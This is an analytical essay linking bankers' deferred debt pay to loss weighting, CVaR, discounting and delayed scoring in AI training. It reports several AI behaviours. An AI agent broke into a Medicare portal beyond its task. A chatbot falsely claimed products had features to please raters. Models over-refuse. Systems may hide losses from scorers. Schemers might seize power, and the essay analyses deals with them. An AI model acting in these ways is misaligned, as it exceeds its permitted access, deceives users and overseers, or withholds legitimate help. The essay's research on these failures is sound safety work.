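These awards are not quite inside debt in Edmans and Liu's sense, because an award that goes to zero at the trigger gives a banker no reason to care how bad a failure is. In that respect they work like the survival bonus that Edmans criticised, although the trigger comes earlier than bankruptcy. UBS's yearly deduction partly fixes this, because losses reduce the award well before the bank is in danger.

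### The write-down at Credit Suisse

On 19 March 2023, after customers had withdrawn huge sums, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, ordered Credit Suisse to write off about 16 billion francs of its loss-absorbing bonds. The employees' contingent capital awards, reportedly worth about $400 million, also lost all their value.

UBS paid Credit Suisse's shareholders about 3 billion francs, or 0.76 francs a share, some 41% of the price two days earlier. A banker paid in both debt and shares lost all of the debt but kept part of the value of the shares, although creditors are normally repaid before shareholders. If bankers elsewhere expect the same treatment, debt awards may still make them fear a rescue, but once a rescue is likely, they will have more to save in their shares than in their debt.

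The government also cancelled the outstanding bonuses of Credit Suisse's executive board, and cut those of the next two levels of management by half and by a quarter. The Federal Administrative Court ruled in 2025 that these cuts were unlawful. In October 2025 the same court held, in a partial decision on bondholders' complaints, that FINMA's write-off also lacked a sufficient legal basis. It found that the bank had still met its capital requirements, so the event that the bonds' terms required for a write-off had not occurred. FINMA and UBS appealed to the Federal Supreme Court.

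The awards did not keep Credit Suisse safe. In 2021, after seven years of granting them, it lost about $5.5 billion when one client, the investment firm Archegos, collapsed. That year it also had to freeze $10 billion of funds linked to the failed lender Greensill. We can't conclude from one bank that such pay has no effect, since nobody knows what its managers would have done without it, and UBS used a similar plan and survived. But the details of the awards suggest why the threat of losing them may have been weak.

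Awards were deferred for three years, so most of those made before 2020 had been paid out by the time of the write-down, and managers who had built up the bank's problems and left could keep theirs. The people who lost most had often joined later or worked in parts of the bank that had done nothing wrong. The capital ratio used as a trigger was also a poor measure of danger. Credit Suisse reported a core capital ratio of about 14% at the end of 2022, twice the level at which ordinary employees' awards would have gone to zero, yet less than three months later it could not survive without help. A manager watching that ratio would have had little reason to worry about their award until customers were already leaving.

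## Giving losses more weight in an AI system's objective

The awards at Credit Suisse depended on a capital ratio that did not reflect most of the danger. An AI system can have a similar flaw in its objective, the quantity that its training leads it to pursue. A person or a program scores the system's work, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score leaves out a loss, training gives the system no reason to avoid it. Developers can respond by giving the losses they do see more weight than gains.

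### The manager's payoff as a loss weight

The comparison below derives the effect of such a weight from the earlier formula for a manager's payoff, α × max(V − D, 0) + β × min(V, D). It is not a finding from research on inside debt.

The manager's payoff, plotted against the company's value V, is a line that bends at D, the company's debt. Each unit of value above D earns the manager α, their fraction of the shares, and each unit lost below D costs them β, their fraction of the debt. The manager therefore needs β/α units of gain above D to make up for one unit of loss below it. This ratio is the loss weight, and it equals relative leverage.

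| Manager holds | Loss weight | What the manager does |
|---|---|---|
| Shares only | 0 | Ignores losses below D and takes the bad gamble |
| Equal fractions of shares and debt | 1 | Chooses whatever has the highest average value |
| 10% of the shares, 25% of the debt | 2.5 | Refuses the bad gamble, and the good one too |
| Debt only | Infinite | Protects D and gains nothing from doing better |

The last row matters for AI because many scores have a maximum. A coding system that gets full marks once its program passes every test gets no further reward for making the program faster or easier to read.

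In Jensen and Meckling's analysis, a manager who holds equal fractions of the firm's debt and equity weighs gains and losses equally, which corresponds to a loss weight of 1. Inside debt therefore corrects for incentives that leave out some losses. It is no reason to count a loss more than an equal gain, so a weight above 1 needs a separate justification.

There are several possible reasons to give losses more weight. The score may leave out some losses. The system may be overconfident, like the manager in an earlier example who needed a weight above 2 to refuse the bad gamble. Or the people who bear a loss may be unable to recover from it, so a unit lost matters more to them than a unit gained. The first reason is closest to the problem that inside debt solves.

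### When the score misses some losses

Scorers cannot see every harm when they check the work. A program may pass its tests and still contain a security flaw, and some losses appear only months later. Scorers may also ignore harm to some people, such as customers whom a sales assistant persuades to buy things they don't need. A score can also have a floor, as a shareholder's payoff does. If a failed task always scores 0, a coding system scores no lower for deleting the customer's files than for leaving the task unfinished.

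Suppose each loss has a probability q of being recorded in the score. A loss of L then lowers the score by q × L on average. Multiplying recorded losses by 1/q brings this average back to L, so the system is neutral again.

For example, a system can choose between a sure gain of 10 and a gamble with a 99% chance of gaining 12 and a 1% chance of losing 300. The gamble is worth 11.88 − 3 = 8.88 on average, which is less than 10, so the system should refuse it. But if the score records only a quarter of the losses and counts the rest as 0, the gamble appears to be worth 11.88 − 0.75 = 11.13 on average. A loss weight of 4 corrects this, because 11.88 − 4 × 0.75 = 8.88.

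The same weight does harm where it isn't needed. If the score records every loss and the rare loss is only 100, the gamble is worth 10.88 and the system should take it. With a weight of 4 it appears to be worth 7.88, so the system wrongly refuses. No single weight works for both cases, since the first requires a weight above about 2.5 and the second a weight below 1.88.

Developers therefore need at least a rough estimate of q, the share of losses that the score records. They could get one by checking a random sample of finished work much more closely than usual. If the close check finds losses of 2,000 and the ordinary score recorded 500 of them, the estimate is a quarter. It can easily be wrong when losses are rare. If the score records only a tenth of losses, a weight of 4, based on the estimate of a quarter, leaves the gamble looking worth 10.68, and the system takes it.

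The correction also assumes that the score misses all kinds of loss equally often. Suppose it records 90% of small errors but only 5% of serious ones. Small errors then need a weight of about 1.1 and serious ones a weight of 20, but a single average weight would mostly reflect the small errors because they are more common. If the score never records harm to a certain group of people, q is zero for that harm and no weight can correct for it. A weight also can't restore differences between losses that the score cuts off at a floor. If the floor is 0, a weight of 4 leaves those losses at 0. If the floor is −50, the same weight turns every loss larger than 50 into −200, whether the real damage was 60 or 10,000.

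If a system can hide losses from the scorer, a higher weight gives it more reason to do so, which can increase the missing losses and lower q. Hiding a loss of 300 avoids a penalty of 300 points at a weight of 1 and 1,200 points at a weight of 4.

### Training on the worst cases

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average outcome in a chosen worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 5%. In the gamble that may lose 300, the worst 5% of cases are the 1% that lose 300 and 4% that gain 12. Their average is −50.4, compared with 10 for the sure gain. A system that maximises CVaR at 5% would therefore refuse the gamble.

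Researchers often calculate CVaR in a form that is easier to optimise. If Z is the outcome, t the worst fraction, and E an average over all cases, then

CVaR = the highest value, over all thresholds η, of η − E[max(η − Z, 0)] / t

The best threshold η is the outcome that separates the worst fraction t from the rest. With η fixed, the expression has the same shape as the creditor's payoff in the first section, D − max(D − V, 0). It is flat above η, and when t is 5% it falls by 20 for every unit below η. Pure CVaR therefore has an infinite loss weight, and a system trained on it gets no reward for improving outcomes that are already above η. A developer can avoid this by mixing CVaR with the plain average. An equal mixture of the average and the CVaR of the worst 5% has a loss weight of 21, and a mixture with only 13% CVaR has a loss weight of about 4.

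*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applied this to the language models behind chatbots. Developers commonly train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which responses people prefer and then scores the language model's responses. Ordinary RLHF maximises the average score. In the CVaR version, the language model writes a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and the training process finds the cutoff score for the worst fraction. It then makes each response below the cutoff less likely, with a stronger push for responses further below it.

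Training only on the worst responses uses little of the data. The worst 5% of a batch of 100 is five responses, and early in training those five may all be bad, so the model never learns what a good response looks like. To avoid this, Chaudhary and colleagues start with a model that has already learned from good examples, train it on whole batches first, and gradually narrow the focus to the worst responses.

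Rare losses cause a more basic difficulty, because a loss weight has no effect on a batch of trials in which no loss is recorded. A loss with a 1% chance per trial is absent from 37% of batches of 100 trials, and in those batches the gamble appears to be worth 12. If the score records only a quarter of losses, 78% of all batches contain no recorded loss. When a loss is recorded, the weight makes the score swing more, which slows learning.

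Developers can test the system in dangerous situations or estimate extreme losses from milder ones. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) take the second approach in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*. They fit a curve from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about rare events, to the outcomes beyond a threshold and use it to estimate CVaR. They test this on a problem with a known best solution and on a financial hedging problem with rare, extreme market movements. The method assumes that the largest losses continue the pattern of the moderately large ones, which is plausible for market prices but less so for an AI system that might fail in a completely new way.

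A system that minimizes CVaR can also make a plan and later abandon it. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a crisis, and everything goes well otherwise. In the crisis, a cautious repair loses 50 for certain, while a bold repair loses 20 with 80% probability and 100 with 20% probability, an average loss of 36. At the start, the crisis makes up the whole of the worst 10% of outcomes, so a system that minimizes the average loss in that 10% plans the bold repair. Once the crisis arrives, the worst 10% of the remaining outcomes under the bold repair all lose 100, so the system switches to the cautious repair.

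The switch makes the original plan worse by its own standard. It also makes the system harder to predict, since someone who approved the plan would see the system carry out a different one. A system can avoid the problem by keeping the threshold it started with instead of recalculating the worst 10% at each step. A fixed loss weight doesn't cause the problem if the system measures gains and losses from the same starting point throughout.

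### Limits, caps and pessimism

A constrained objective maximises the average gain while keeping expected harm below a limit. In practice, training often enforces the limit by subtracting a penalty for harm from the gain and raising the penalty until the system meets the limit. The penalty is in effect a loss weight that the training process sets automatically.

Safe RLHF, a method of this kind for language models, limits the average harm score. Chaudhary and colleagues point out that very harmless responses can therefore make up for harmful ones. If 99 responses each have a harm score of −1 and one has a score of 99, the average is 0. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, similarly describe most existing safety training as neutral towards risk. A limit's effect also depends on what the score records. The gamble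 that may lose 300 has an expected loss of 3, so a limit of 2 ought to block it, but it passes if the score records an expected loss of only 0.75.

A capped objective limits how much any gain can be worth. Debt does this abruptly at D. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) propose a smooth version:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−kw)

Here w is the value in dollars of the resources the system controls, and k sets how risk-averse it is. At a k of 0.01, the system prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. However large w gets, u can never exceed 1, but if w fell to −$500, u would fall to −147. A system that starts with nothing would therefore refuse even a 1% risk of losing $500, no matter how much it could gain.

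Thornley and MacAskill want this curve as protection against a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. With this curve, such a system would prefer a modest, likely payment to a risky attempt to seize power. They warn that too much risk aversion would backfire. Suppose the system can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. At a k of 0.01, stealing scores 0.09 and cooperating scores 0.50, so the system cooperates. At a k of 0.1, which makes it more risk-averse, stealing scores 0.63 and cooperating scores 0.51, so it steals.

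Pessimism is useful when nobody knows how likely the loss is. Suppose plausible estimates for the gamble range from 0.1% to 3%. A pessimistic system assumes 3%, so it values the gamble that may lose 300 at only 2.64. Unlike a fixed loss weight, this caution fades as evidence accumulates and the range narrows. But a system that never takes the gamble doesn't collect that evidence, so someone else has to collect it.

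The table applies each objective to the two gambles, assuming a 1% chance of loss and a score that records every loss. The system compares each result with the sure gain of 10. It should refuse the first gamble and take the second.

| Objective | Gamble that may lose 300 | Gamble that may lose 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 8.88, refuses | 10.88, takes it |
| Loss weight of 4 | −0.12, refuses | 7.88, refuses |
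| Average of the worst 5% | −50.4, refuses | −10.4, refuses |
| Average, with a limit of 2 on expected loss | Over the limit, refuses | 10.88, takes it |
| Capped curve with k = 0.01, in dollars | −7.6, refuses | 9.96, narrowly refuses |
| Pessimism, assuming a 3% chance of loss | 2.64, refuses | 8.64, refuses |

If the aim is to maximise average value and the records are complete, the plain average is always right. The limit succeeds here only because 2 lies between the two expected losses of 3 and 1. If the score recorded only a quarter of losses, both the plain average and the limit would wrongly accept the first gamble. The more cautious objectives protect against unrecorded losses, but they also reject a good gamble when the records are complete.

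### Experiments on language models

Chaudhary and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2 and GPT-J, two small, old language models. The models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, or continue hostile comments without adding abuse. The models trained on the worst cases did better than those trained on the average of all cases, especially on the most negative prompts.

One of their examples suggests caution about these scores. The prompt is part of a review that calls the film awful and its plot stupid, and it ends with "The acting". The ordinary model continued with a muddled passage that scored −1.50. The risk-averse model wrote that the acting "was fantastic" and that it would watch the film over and over, which scored +0.69 but contradicted the rest of the review. The reward model measured only sentiment, so incoherence didn't count as a loss.

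*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows the drawback more clearly. It compares a very small model trained on its worst 10% of responses with one trained on its worst 90%, which is close to ordinary training. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Task | Part of the responses measured | Trained on worst 10% | Trained on worst 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
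| Film reviews | Worst 20% | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Film reviews | Worst 80% | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Avoiding harmful replies | Worst 20% | 8.48 | 5.57 |
| Avoiding harmful replies | Worst 80% | 9.14 | 8.74 |

For film reviews, better results in the worst cases seem to come with worse results in ordinary ones, but the difference of 0.10 could easily be chance, because the figures varied between training runs with a standard deviation of about 0.25. For harmful replies, the model trained on the worst 10% did better on both measures, by margins that were large compared with the variation between runs. Liu and colleagues found the same on a task about toxic language. This is plausible when nearly all the harm is in the worst cases, since a system can then remove it without doing much worse elsewhere.

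They also trained a single model that takes the desired worst fraction as an input. On film reviews it scored 0.67 in the worst 20% and 0.90 in the worst 80%, about as well as the better of the two specialised models in each case. A developer could therefore ask for more caution on medical questions than on poetry without training two models.

The same idea applies to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, often with tools. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) reports that its method led to lower risk in the worst cases than other methods did, in tests on agents built from four different language models. An automated scorer rated the risk of each step, so the result provides little evidence about dangers the scorer doesn't recognise.

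### Whether the caution carries over to higher stakes

Developers can't safely let a system practise on decisions that could cause a catastrophe, so they have to train it on small stakes and hope it behaves the same way when the stakes are large. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, test this with hypothetical gambles based on the capped curve. They train models on low-stakes choices, then ask them to choose between a safe "cooperate" option and a riskier one with prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger than in training.

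Before training, the model Qwen3-8B chose the safe option about 2% of the time. Training it to imitate worked answers raised this to about 70%, training it on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52%, and adjusting its internal activity while it ran raised it to 39%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the caution carries over partly, but too inconsistently to serve as a reliable failsafe. At 70%, a system making ten such choices independently would choose safely all ten times only about 3% of the time.

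In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead wrote short first-person descriptions of a cautious character, which included statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and the formula for the capped curve. They gave one copy of the model a description, then trained a second copy, without the description, to answer open-ended questions as the first did. This training did not include the gamble format used in the test.

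The table shows the results for Gemma-4-31B, the largest of the four models, with the best of twelve descriptions. It also shows results for "tie-training", Zhang and colleagues' method of training the model on worked answers to questions in the test format, some of which have several equally good options. Each figure is the share of questions on which the model chose the option that is best under the capped curve.

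| Test | Before training | Character training | Tie-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium stakes | 25% | 86% | 90% |
| Astronomical stakes | 2.5% | 96.5% | 86.5% |
| Hours of computing time instead of money | 23.3% | 81.3% | 54.4% |
| Lives saved | 14.7% | 14.7% | 34.7% |
| A user's money | 21.3% | 26.0% | 80.7% |
| Accepting a worthwhile risk | 82.0% | 61.5% | 98.5% |

The result for astronomical stakes is impressive, but it depends heavily on the wording of the description. The other eleven descriptions gave between 38% and 90.5%. Statements about what the model is like worked better than step-by-step procedures, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse. The result also depends on the model, since Qwen3.8-27B went only from 6% to 31% even with the description that worked best for it.

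The last row shows that after character training, the model turned down more risks that it should have accepted. In a separate test of gambles close to the point of indifference, it was too cautious every time. Tie-training avoided this but had a different weakness. When Dhoot and colleagues removed the list of options and asked for a free choice, models trained on worked answers often put their whole budget into the gamble. Part of what they learned seems to have been how to answer questions that list the options.

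The poor results for lives and for a user's money may be partly intentional. Under the descriptions, the model should be cautious with its own resources and follow users' wishes with theirs. That fits Thornley and MacAskill's aim of making it unattractive to seize resources. But this kind of risk aversion does little for a developer who wants the system to weigh harm to other people more heavily, so it can't replace the correction for missing losses.

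Some commercial models already become more cautious as stakes rise. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a sure sum and a gamble with equal chances of paying half or one and a half times an average amount. They looked for the sure sum at which each model was indifferent. The results also imply a loss weight. If a model is indifferent between a sure $8.5 million and an even chance of $5 million or $15 million, taking the gamble means risking a $3.5 million loss for a possible $6.5 million gain, so the model weights losses about 1.9 times as heavily as gains.

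| Model | Average value given up for certainty, $10 gamble | Same, $10 million gamble | Implied loss weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0% | About 8% | 1.0, rising to 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% | 1.2, rising to 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | About 10% | About 24% | 1.5, rising to 2.8 |

A test with small sums would therefore understate how cautious these models are with large ones. Mikaelson and colleagues don't know whether the pattern comes from human habits in the training data or from safety training. The choices were also hypothetical and at even odds, so they may not predict what an agent does when a disaster is unlikely.

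Their realistic scenarios contain something closer to the bend at D. When a bad result would close a bridge or lead the authorities to seize a bank, some models treated that threshold as one they must not cross, and their choices hardly changed with the wording of the question. When the bad result was only a lower number, such as less revenue, models that had been cautious were much easier to sway. Clearly stating where serious losses begin may therefore make a system's caution more dependable.

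### What the extra caution costs

A language model can nearly always avoid a recorded loss by refusing to answer. Suppose a helpful answer to a medical question gains 1, a harmful one loses 5, and the model's answers are harmful 5% of the time. Answering is worth 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70 on average, and refusing is worth 0. If the objective multiplies losses by 4, answering appears to be worth 0.95 − 1.00 = −0.05, so the model refuses.

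The result changes if the developer counts refusal as a loss. Someone who gets no answer misses a benefit worth 0.70 on average. If the score records this as −0.70, the weight of 4 turns it into −2.80, and answering becomes the better choice again. A company's loan contract fixes D, and a court can enforce it, but only the people who design an AI system's score decide where its losses begin. Giving losses more weight makes that decision matter more.

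An agent can avoid recorded losses by doing nothing, and the harm from inaction may be harder to notice. A trading agent that leaves a customer's savings in cash never records a trading loss, though inflation slowly reduces what the money can buy. An agent monitoring a factory might leave a failing machine running because a shutdown has a visible cost, while its score may not include a penalty for a later breakdown caused by its inaction.

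Models may already show some of this excess caution. Mikaelson and colleagues find that recent models are generally closer to neutral than older ones, but Claude Opus 5.5 refuses very often. They worry that models are moving towards two extremes, refusing too much or sticking rigidly to average values. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) compare 50 language models and find that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty makes them more averse to risk. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score is associated with a 2% to 8% fall in its appetite for risk, and the caution also affects its economic forecasts. So even training that doesn't involve gambles can change how a model weighs losses, and a developer who adds a loss weight may get more caution than intended.

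Training for caution can also make models less patient. In experiments by Dhoot and colleagues, all four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards over larger later ones. A small reward now is often the safer choice, so caution and impatience may be hard to separate. But a system that avoids risk by favouring the short term could neglect the losses that take years to appear.

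## Judging AI systems by later outcomes, and stakes that could be forfeited

An executive pension can make a manager care about distant losses because it arrives late and may never arrive at all. AI developers can copy the delay by scoring a system's work after its consequences are clear. The threat of forfeiture is harder to copy because it only works on someone who has something to lose.

### What a later loss counts for today

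In reinforcement learning, the objective usually adds up rewards over many steps, multiplying each by a discount factor, γ, once for every step of delay. A loss of 100 that comes n steps later therefore counts as 100 × γⁿ.

| Steps until a loss of 100 | Counts as, if γ = 0.95 | Counts as, if γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 59.9 | 90.4 |
| 50 | 7.7 | 60.5 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 36.6 |

With a discount factor (γ) of 0.95, a system would accept a loss of 100 fifty steps ahead in return for a gain of 8 now. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that discounting has the same effect, on average, as a fixed chance of 1 − γ that everything stops at each step. A discount factor of 0.99 therefore suits a system expected to run for about 100 steps, while 0.95 suits one expected to run for about 20, which resembles a manager who plans to leave before the loan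 goes bad.

Developers could choose a discount factor close to 1, but this makes learning harder. According to *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), distant rewards vary more and are harder to estimate, and discounting them generally makes training more stable.

A developer might instead discount losses less than gains, for example with a discount factor per step of 0.99 for losses and 0.95 for gains. The weight on losses relative to gains then grows with delay. A loss and an equal gain count the same today, but the loss counts 1.5 times as much if both are ten steps ahead, and 7.9 times as much if both are fifty steps ahead.

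Unfortunately, such a system doesn't keep to its plans. Suppose it can take a gain of 100 that leads to a loss of 90 ten steps later. Its view of the deal changes as the gain gets closer:

| Steps until the gain | Gain counts as | Loss counts as | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35.8 | 66.6 | Refuse |
| 10 | 59.9 | 73.6 | Refuse |
| 0 | 100 | 81.4 | Accept |

The system plans to refuse but then accepts. CVaR can cause a similar reversal. If the system discounted gains and losses by the same factor, its choice would not depend on when it compared them.

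*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) proves that a system can't always keep its plans consistent if it adds up objectives with different discount factors and ignores its own history. In the paper's example, an agent chooses each day between work and play, with a discount factor of 0.9 for work and 0.5 for play. Working every day is worth 3.00 and playing every day is worth 1.00, but playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 3.20, so the agent plays today. It faces the same choice each day and ends up always playing, which is the plan it ranked lowest of the three.

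Pitis proposes letting the system carry its earlier weights forward. After each step, it multiplies the weight of each objective by that objective's discount factor. In the example with gains and losses, the weight on losses relative to gains grows by about 4% a step. After 20 steps, this relative weight is 2.3, and the system refuses the deal, as it had planned. But after 100 steps it is 62, so a system that runs long enough would become too cautious to do anything useful. Pitis suggests resetting the weights now and then, or letting the old ones fade, which gives up some consistency.

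Using one high discount factor for everything and adding a fixed loss weight is simpler and keeps plans consistent, though training still has to cope with distant rewards. Copying human time preferences wouldn't avoid inconsistent plans, because many experiments cited in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) suggest that people don't discount at a constant rate.

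### Waiting for the result

A discount factor has no effect on a loss that the score doesn't include. Developers usually train chatbots on ratings that people give right after reading a response. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that this rewards immediate approval. *Position* (2026), a paper about language models and well-being, adds that raters tend to favour responses that agree with the user and smooth over discomfort, even when this leads to worse results later. It cites a reported case in which a speculative late-night chat grew into days of continuous use, while the user slept and ate less and lost touch with reality. A rater who saw any one of those replies on its own might have liked it.

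With delayed scoring, the developer stores a record of the work and scores it once the result is known. That can take weeks, as a case in Australia shows. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurer, and opened non-public files. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the breach to 18 June, during an internal test of the model's abilities. OpenAI discovered it 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the Australian government on 10 September. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

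Someone who scored only the agent's research on 18 June would have missed the break-in, even though the harm did not take 54 days to happen. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawing on documents released in parliament, reports that OpenAI found the break-in by reviewing billions of test and training runs, and that the government's own systems had not detected it. Delaying a score therefore helps with hidden losses only if somebody goes back and reviews what the agent did.

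Waiting also slows learning. If a system completes 1,000 tasks a day, it will finish another 54,000 before a score that takes 54 days to arrive can change its behaviour. By then the developer may have replaced it with a version that makes different mistakes.

Evaluators have to wait even longer when losses are rare. Take the earlier choice between a sure gain of 10 and a gamble with a 99% chance of gaining 12 and a 1% chance of losing 300. Suppose one agent takes the sure gain every day and another always gambles. The gambler does worse on average, but it has a 98% chance of being ahead after two days and a 93% chance after a week. That chance doesn't fall below half until day 69.

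Developers can shorten the wait by replaying the past. *ReLiveGym* (2026) runs agents through weeks of recorded events, so the outcomes are already available. In one method, the agent receives a note after each simulated day that lists its earlier decisions, how they turned out, and figures such as the number of false alarms. In another, three agents run at once, and each day only the decisions of the agent with the best record take effect. To save money, this method drops weaker agents on days 2 and 7. If losses were as rare as those in the example, it would usually keep the gambler. Replay also works better for forecasts than for actions that would have changed what happened next.

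Even when the result is known, it may be hard to tell which action caused it. If an agent takes 200 actions and receives one bad score at the end, simple training methods make all 200 less likely, including the harmless ones. *RELACE* (2026) tries to estimate each action's share in the result. After the task ends, it measures how likely the model was to take each action, first with the information available at the time and then with the final outcome added. The difference between the two likelihoods is the estimate. In a case like the Medicare breach, knowing that the agent ended up inside the portal might make the intrusive request look much more likely, while hardly changing the likelihood of an ordinary web search.

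This estimate depends on the model's own understanding of cause and effect, which may be wrong. Outcomes also have causes outside the agent's control. A customer who follows an AI system's investment advice may lose money because the whole market fell. The longer the wait before judging an outcome, the more time there is for such events to affect it.

### Simulating the consequences

A developer who can't wait for the real outcome can show raters a prediction of it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with chatbots that give advice. In their main test, a customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features and prices of three products, but the customer has to ask about them. The score is −1 if the customer buys a product without the feature and 0 if they buy nothing. If they buy a product with the feature,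 the score is the lowest price of any such product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1.

Liang and colleagues trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation. For the other version, a language model simulated the customer's decision and revealed whether the product met the requirement before giving a rating. Language models played the customers and raters throughout training. There were 10,000 training examples for each kind of advice.

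As the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose while the real value of their purchases fell. In one example, it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none of the available models did. The version trained with simulated outcomes told the customer that no option had 8K resolution.

Liang and colleagues then assigned 100 people to each of the two versions. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return the product.

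| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the result (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings are a poor guide because, as the first row shows, people liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought.

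The method works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed. A false promise of 8K resolution may persuade the customer to buy, but it doesn't change the simulated television's resolution. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulator makes mistakes, as long as it doesn't take the chatbot's claims as facts. The improvement also carried over to some tests outside shopping. On a test for made-up answers, the average score rose from 0.44 before training to 0.50 with simulated outcomes, but was 0.43 with immediate ratings.

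This was an easy case for simulation, though. A table of product features contained the answer, and participants learned the outcome moments after a pretend purchase. The experiment shows that telling raters the true outcome helps when that outcome is known, but it doesn't test whether a simulator can predict harm that takes months to appear. Removing the chatbot's incentive to exaggerate doesn't help with a loss that the simulator fails to predict. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that one simple simulated outcome may not be enough where causes and effects unfold over many stages.

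Later systems use predictions to check an agent while it works. In *SafePred* (2026), a language model predicts the short-term and long-term consequences of each action before the agent takes it, and rates the risk. It doesn't simulate every step in between, because such simulations are unreliable when websites change or someone is trying to trick the agent. *JANUS* (2026) trains a model to summarise what an agent will probably do next, and then judge whether that is safe.

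A simulator can be accurate on average and still miss rare but serious harm. If one task in a hundred leads to a break-in, a simulator that always predicts no break-in is right 99% of the time. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of research on such simulators, concludes that accuracy alone doesn't show that they are safe to rely on, and that their errors can persist when a system learns from these simulators. Developers could reduce this risk by comparing a sample of predictions with what happened months later and using the results to correct the simulator. The system itself would still learn from the fast predictions.

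### Why a score is not a pension

With delayed scoring, the developer finds a bad result and changes the AI system so that similar behaviour becomes less likely. This doesn't require the system to want anything. A pension affects the decision beforehand, because the manager wants the money and can foresee losing it.

A trained model doesn't necessarily value its score in this way. A model that has learned to write programs that pass tests may have acquired only the habits that produce such programs, without caring about the score itself. If so, telling it that it will lose points next year would give it no reason to be careful.

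Even if the reward would serve a model's goals, the model might be replaced before receiving it. An executive may expect to draw a pension for decades, while developers often replace their models within a year. The successor might have different goals, so giving it the reward might do nothing for the goals of the model that earned it.

Legal penalties aren't a substitute either. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out that AI systems are the property of the companies that make them and have no wealth a court could take. They also argue that threatening these systems with punishment would deter little, because a system whose goals differ from its owner's already expects to be shut down or reprogrammed. If it thinks the chance of this is 95% however it behaves, certain shutdown as a punishment would raise that chance by only 5 percentage points.

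### Promising to pay an AI system

In Redwood Research's June 2025 article *Making deals with early schemers*, Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris propose giving AI systems something to lose. A "schemer" is an AI that secretly works against its developers. An early schemer has at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future, and it expects more capable models to replace it soon.

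The developer would offer such a system a payment for admitting its real goals, ending its sabotage and helping to make later systems safe. Since an AI can't own money, the payment would go to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of it would stay in escrow until people had better tools for judging whether the AI had done what it agreed to do. The AI could then direct the money to any harmless purpose, such as a cause it favoured or computing time for itself.

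Such a promise resembles an unsecured claim on a company. The AI receives the payment only if the people who promised it are still in control when it falls due and keep their word. An AI that wants the payment therefore stands to lose by helping a dangerous successor take over. Escrow would protect the money if the developer went bankrupt, but the AI would still depend on trustees and courts to release it.

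A fixed payment would have the weakness that Edmans found in survival bonuses, because the AI would lose the same amount whether the damage was limited or total.

The deal also has to be worth more to the AI than its alternatives. Suppose taking over would be worth 1,000 to the AI and the promised payment 100. With a 1% chance of success, an attempt is worth 10, so the AI should accept the deal if it believes the chance of payment is above 10%. With a 20% chance of success, an attempt is worth 200, and even a certain payment of 100 wouldn't be enough. Redwood Research notes that a larger offer can make up for some doubt about payment, but one that is too large is harder to believe.

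Salib and Goldstein would go further and give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. They don't think a contract to keep the peace would work, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful takeover. They rely on many small trades, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. In their model, attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 5,000 and one trade is worth only 3 to each side. But trade can continue, and after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained more than it would from an attack.

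This calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more trades, but that is true only for a very patient AI. With a discount factor of γ, an endless series of trades worth 3 each has a discounted value of 3/(1 − γ), which is 300 when γ is 0.99 and 3,000 when it is 0.999. The value exceeds 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. So if the AI sees more than a 0.06% chance that its developer will replace it before the next trade, it expects to gain more by attacking than by trading. The payoffs are illustrative, and larger trades would make peace easier to sustain. Still, an AI that expects a short life has much less to gain from future trade.

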